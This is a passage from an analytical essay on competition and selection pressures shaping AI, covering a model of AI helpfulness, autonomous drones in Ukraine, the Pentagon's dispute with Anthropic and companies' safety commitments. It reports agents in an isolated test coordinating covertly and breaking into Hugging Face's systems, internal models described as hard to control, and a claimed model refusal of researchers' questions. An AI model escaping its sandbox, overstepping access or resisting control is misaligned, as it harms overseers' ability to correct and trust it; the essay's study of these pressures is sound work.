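The model's results depend heavily on its definition of "aligned" as a service that requires the AI to give something up. An AI that earns money by translating documents and spends it all on more servers counts as self-directed, and therefore as harmful in the equation for human growth, though many people would call it useful. The model is better suited to studying whether AIs would help people without being paid, which is only part of what people want from them.

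Lo and Zhao also assume the harm itself rather than deriving it from competition for land, energy or food, so their model cannot show that premise 6 of the general argument is true. It shows what would happen if AIs that looked after themselves did reduce human numbers.

The hedge also depends on instances choosing independently, so that a 20% chance of helping means 20% of them help in every cycle. If all the instances in a lineage act alike, either all of them help in a given cycle or none do. With the same costs and risks and no self-restoration, selection then favours never helping unless people target with more than 99.4% accuracy, above which it favours always helping.

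The evidence on independence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agree with one another more than they agree with the right answers, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that even models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. These findings make it more plausible that models would fail together instead of choosing independently. But Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Only about 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, so even agents that could coordinate did not all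 act the same way.

The model also omits law and ownership. A company owns each commercial lineage and can retrain or withdraw it, and courts can hold the company liable for damage. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human organisations carry out much of the selection. Chakraborty includes them in another mathematical model, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026). In that model, governance stabilises coexistence, and ties between people and AI endanger it if they grow without limit or are hard to reverse.

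Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming that AIs could not restore themselves. The helpful share was large enough for people in 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 36% when people also gave rewards worth 20% of normal yield, and to 99.7% when Lo and Zhao made four of the ranges more favourable. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities of survival. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain, because there is no record of failures that would have destroyed every copy of an AI if people had not restored it.

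### How fast behaviour could change

Most of these results describe where selection leads, assuming that AIs get there immediately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper, suggests how long it might take. In its main example, the environment changes so that the best behaviour is to choose an action 60% of the time instead of 40%, and only one individual in 10,000 already does so. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. This falls to about 22 generations if AIs also pass on what they learn, and to about 6 if they search for improvements as well.

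With cycles of three months to a year, 145 generations would take 36 to 145 years, and 6 would take 18 months to 6 years. If the measure guiding the AIs' search reflected what people rewarded, AIs could become helpful within a few years of people starting to reward helpfulness, and could stop helping about as quickly if people lost interest.

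## Armies and AI companies under pressure from rivals

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs come to behave in whatever way people reward. Armies at war and companies in competition reward behavior that helps them win or keep up with their rivals, respectively. If rivalry is moving decisions from people to machines, the effect should be easiest to see in Ukraine, where people die when their army falls behind, and among the few companies that build the most capable models.

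### The growth of drone warfare

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had a few dozen Turkish Bayraktar drones, which cost millions of dollars each. Soldiers on both sides used hobby drones to find targets for artillery. By 2023 both armies were strapping explosives to small racing drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, and its procurement agency ordered 300% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

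Drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to a former Ukrainian defence minister cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Their share of casualties is lower. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or badly wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 71%, to drones. The 302,000 in the title is the defence ministry's count up to late October. The ministry checks each hit on video, but outsiders cannot verify the numbers, and Moscow publishes no full count. The figures also include drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so they do not measure the effect of AI.

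Drone strikes on Russian forces have increased much faster than the casualties they cause. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives over 257,000 verified strikes for October, nearly 2.5 times as many as in January. Drones killed or wounded almost 30,000 Russians in January and, at the rate of the first 25 days of October, would have killed or wounded about 34,500 that month, only about 15% more. Casualties per thousand strikes therefore fell from roughly 290 to 134. Some of the extra strikes must have hit equipment, shelters or other drones. But Russian troops have also changed how they fight, and have largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones easily spot and hit any vehicle within about 20 kilometres of the front.

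### Jamming and onboard guidance

A piloted drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can drown out with noise or imitate to send false commands. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that faced drones programmed to return to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit switched its jammer on and off, so each drone flew back and forth until it ran out of fuel.

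A drone that can finish an attack by itself is much less vulnerable to this. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot flew it towards a moving car, selected the car on a screen and let go of the controls. A small onboard computer, trained on hours of combat footage, can steer the drone over the last 500 metres.

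Whether self-guidance is worth adding to a drone depends on how often jammers cut the link to its pilot. As an invented example, suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60% of the time if the link holds and never if a jammer cuts it, while a self-guiding drone hits 45% of the time either way. The self-guiding drone hits more often if jammers cut more than 25% of links. If guidance adds a fifth to the price and the army wants the most hits for its money, the threshold rises to 37.5%.

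Jamming by each side gave the other a reason to buy autonomous weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine, whether or not either army believed that machines aim better than people. Jamming has selected for whatever escapes it, as Müller and colleagues would expect of any imperfect control, with engineers supplying the new designs.

Russia and Ukraine copy each other within months, and sometimes faster. In 2024, Russian units began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units had large numbers of them the following year. Ukraine announced a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in February 2024, and Russia announced one that December. The officer who runs the Ukrainian jamming unit says that when Russian engineers change the software or hardware of a type of drone, the unit can lose its ability to bring that type down overnight.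 By comparison, Ngāpuhi kept their lead in muskets for several years.

Hardware spreads more slowly than ideas. The same officer needed about 150 units of a piece of equipment that depended on American chips, and after ten or eleven months he had received 12 units.

### Who chooses the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that the drone had probably picked its own target.

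The evidence that the software chose the target is good but not conclusive. Unexploded drones from earlier attacks had no antennas for remote control, but they could have been following a pre-programmed route. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that specialists could also read the unencrypted computer inside them. From its images and code, they concluded that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software apparently chose what to hit there.

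As of late 2026, people and machines divide the work roughly as follows:

| System | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary piloted drone | The target and the path to it | Little beyond keeping the drone steady |
| Lupynis and some Russian long-range drones | The target | How to reach it at the end of the flight |
| Experimental Russian drones, as in Zaporizhzhia | The area, and the kinds of object to attack | Which object to hit, and when |
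| SPECTR, a Ukrainian system on trial | What to do | Which options to suggest to commanders |
| Coordinated swarms, which both sides expect | Where and when to launch | Most of the rest |

Software that chooses its own targets still makes many mistakes. On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones in daylight. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*, an adviser to Ukraine's president explains that jammers around the capital had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones had only their own guidance and hit the city essentially "at random". UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the military analyst Rob Lee, who also reports a significant number of recognition errors but adds that Russia plans to put AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027.

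An attacker who doesn't mind killing civilians can tolerate those errors and even learn from them. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin's view that Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a test range and judges the results from footage that residents post online. If he is right, the less scrupulous side gets more practice, which gives it a competitive advantage unrelated to the quality of its engineers.

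Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, argues that Ukraine may have to let AI make decisions in defence if Russia lets it make them in attack. He told NPR that Ukraine would otherwise lose, because machines decide in microseconds and people take minutes, hours or days. Azhnyuk has a financial interest in selling weapons, but his country is also under attack, and his reasoning matches premise 4 of the general argument, that nobody can stay out.

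The argument is strongest for shooting down drones, where there is little time to react and no pilot aboard to kill. Ukraine already has automated gun turrets that recognise incoming drones, and one brought down a Russian long-range drone with about 50 rounds, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. The argument is weaker for attacks on soldiers and vehicles. The pilot in NPR's test selected his target before the computer took over, and the weak point was the radio link rather than his reaction time. So far, Ukraine has been able to copy Russia's guidance without letting the software choose targets, as Russia is willing to do.

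Drones have not replaced soldiers either. Ukraine's drone forces reported 82 of their own killed between September and November, against 50,289 Russians killed or wounded, which shows how much safer it is to fight from a distance. An officer quoted by UNIAN says infantry now often act as observers and leave the killing to drones. Yet Russia still pays, pressures and coerces men to enlist, and Ukrainian intelligence has said Russia is prepared to mobilise about 300,000 in 2026 and as many again in 2027, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October* (2026) reports. Even the war with the most drones still requires mass armies, a need that once gave men some bargaining power.

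### Biddle on weapons and skill

The fall in casualties per strike is consistent with the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument in *Military Power* (2004) that how forces fight explains the results of battles better than which weapons they have. He thought that by 1918 armies had worked out methods for surviving modern firepower. Attackers spread out, use cover and move under suppressing fire. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves.

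Biddle tested his theory on battles that a theory based on weapons or numbers should have explained well. In March 1918, when machine guns and barbed wire were supposed to make attack nearly hopeless, German infantry with hardly any tanks broke through the British lines. In July 1944, near Caen, the British attacked with a huge superiority in tanks and aircraft, ran into deep German defences and lost several hundred tanks in three days. Biddle still thinks weapons matter, because deadlier ones do more harm to troops in the open and so widen the gap between armies that know how to hide and armies that don't.

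In 2023 he judged in *Foreign Affairs* that the war in Ukraine was an evolution, not a revolution. Drones have since replaced artillery as the cause of most deaths, a larger change than his judgement suggests. He could fairly answer that the front still moves slowly and that soldiers have responded to drones by dispersing and digging in, much as earlier generations did under shelling.

Skill explains so much when near equals fight because each side copies the other's weapons. The weapons soon differ little, so only the way people use them can decide the battle. A fairer test of whether weapons matter would be an army that had refused drones altogether, and neither army in this war has tried that. Biddle's finding is compatible with Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism because competition may force every serious army to adopt a technology without determining which of them wins.

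Inventing a technology first may not help much either. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British at first saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and changed naval war.

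### Electricity and the slow transformation of armies

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect AI to change armies broadly but slowly, because they think it is more like electricity than like a missile. Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need many other inventions before they bring their main benefits. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity had its full effect on factory productivity only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central engine that drove all their machines with a separate motor for each.

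Armies and navies went through something similar, using electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and firing guns. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could fire their guns together from a single trigger. None of these uses alone transformed war. Ding and Dafoe think the effect came from many such uses adding up, along with the extra weapons that electrified factories could produce.

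They infer that such a technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in battle, against Japan in 1904. But it had too few electrical engineers and factories to electrify its forces as Britain did, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

More than a century later, Russia seems to have been first again. Dubow (2026) points out in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia built the weapon used in Zaporizhzhia despite struggling in the AI race. The 1904 case suggests that this doesn't count against Ding and Dafoe, because building one clever device has never required a strong industry. The parts are also cheap. According to Kryzhanivska, some of the Russian systems run on a hobbyist's computer board or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

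Horowitz suggested in 2018 that military AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies if it stayed close to civilian technology. This has happened with drones, but it is much less clear whether it will happen with supply, maintenance, intelligence and planning. The industrial weakness that Ding and Dafoe describe is already visible. Ukrainian intelligence found 37 foreign-made components in a device that protects Russian drones from jamming, and says that sanctions have made some of them hard to get.

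I trust the slow timetable less than any other part of the comparison. Electrification took decades largely because people had to train engineers, rebuild factories and invent whatever was missing, but AI can do some of that work itself, starting with the software.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While armies in Ukraine were deciding how much to hand over to machines, the US Defense Department was arguing with Anthropic over who should set limits on how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

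Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

In a public statement that day, Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed, but said that today's models were not reliable enough for them. The department held that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces use a tool they have bought.

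Anthropic lost the contract, and on 27 February President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes these measures. In March the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

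Rivals quickly took the work. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted terms for work on the department's secret networks, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Hegseth's declaration. OpenAI said the deal ruled out using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and based these limits largely on existing law and policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the deal had been rushed and had looked opportunistic, and the company amended it.

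Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic meant well. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable fear of risk, not a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did require a bad motive.

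Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

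Anthropic and the department both said they wanted reliable AI, but Anthropic meant a model that would not kill the wrong people, while the department meant one that would not refuse an order. The department told the court that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. A buyer who wants reliability can therefore select for caution or for obedience, depending on which failure worries them more.

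The case counts partly against premise 4, because Anthropic refused a very powerful customer and is still one of the leading AI companies, although it warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars. But its refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because those now depend on the law, the department's own rules and the terms its rivals accepted.

### Safety promises with exceptions for rivals

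Competition has also changed what AI companies promise about their own models. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards fell behind. This good practice spread by imitation, much as the Prussian general staff had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies.

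Some AI companies have also pointed to competition when loosening their safety commitments. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, citing a global competition for leadership in AI. That April, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it said it would announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

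In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, the same week it refused Hegseth's demand. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish more about risks, and to delay only under narrower conditions, such as when it believes it is in the lead.

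A conditional promise could help begin an agreement, because it lets rivals know that restraint will be met with restraint. But a lapse by the least careful company can undo it. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping its safeguards in a given year, and any lapse releases the others. The chance that all the promises hold is 59%. With ten companies it is 35%, even though each company is as careful as before and most would rather keep the rules.

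A company may also use its competitors as an excuse to drop an expensive promise it wanted to drop anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether competition was the real reason, because the company would say the same thing either way.

### Pressure in the other direction

Some buyers do pay for better work. In December 2026 Amazon released a model called Ergo. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, in The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and cost a tenth as much. If Ergo costs 10 cents a task and Claude costs a dollar, the extra 90 cents prevents a failure one time in five. Claude is then the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $4.50, about the price of a few minutes of a programmer's time. This gives companies a strong reason to build models that do what the customer asked,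 but no reason to protect anyone else.

Companies have also delayed releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a downloadable model to run more safety tests, and released it about a month later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. Neither company lost its place among the leaders by waiting. These cases suggest that a leading company can wait weeks or months without falling behind, but they don't show that it could wait years.

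Longer delays to model releases may be coming. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

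Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that doesn't release a model can still use it for research and to build the next one. The public would then see restraint while the race continued inside the companies, and customers, who have done much of the selecting until now, would no longer influence which models succeed.

### Agreements among rivals

The obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious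 incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

Those absences matter more than the vague wording because OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Google, and both have said in their own policies that they may change what they do if a rival is less careful. The Tokugawa shogunate could restrain Japanese villages because it could see who had guns and punish those who used them, but the Paris Call doesn't provide for monitoring or punishment.

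In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but neither can check that the other is keeping it. A limit on autonomous drones would be harder to agree on because the drones are useful, and harder to verify because a software change can let a drone that waits for a pilot's decision act without one.

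National law could bind companies more firmly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law, but if one did, American companies could no longer tell themselves that an American rival would release the same model anyway, though they could still say this about a Chinese rival.

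### What armies are breeding for

People do the selecting in all these cases. Ukraine has built a market in which combat units earn points for each hit they can prove on video and spend them on more drones, jammers and other equipment. Designs that work well for soldiers sell more, and manufacturers copy and modify them, so the designs meet Lewontin's conditions, even though the drones have no goal of spreading and do not benefit from it. Hegseth chose among companies, and the companies choose among safety policies, partly by watching one another.

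The scheme also shares the usual weakness of selecting by a measure, since it rewards what a camera can confirm. A unit that deters an enemy column from advancing earns less than one that lets the column advance and then destroys it. A drone with no radio link sends back no video, so fully autonomous weapons are at a disadvantage unless a second drone films the result. That may slightly slow their adoption in Ukraine, although nobody designed the rule to do so.

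These weapons are thoroughly domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. The evidence from Ukraine and Washington therefore gives little support to premise 2, the claim that competition favours AIs that spread at people's expense. It gives more support to premise 3, the claim that those who delegate more to machines gain an advantage over those who delegate less, at least where jammers make human control unreliable.

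People can deliberately choose systems that they have less control over. Armies want drones that carry on when their pilots lose contact, and the Pentagon wants an AI model whose maker cannot make it refuse requests. Both are sensible things to want in a war, but the Russian drones that Ukrainians recovered had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back after launch.
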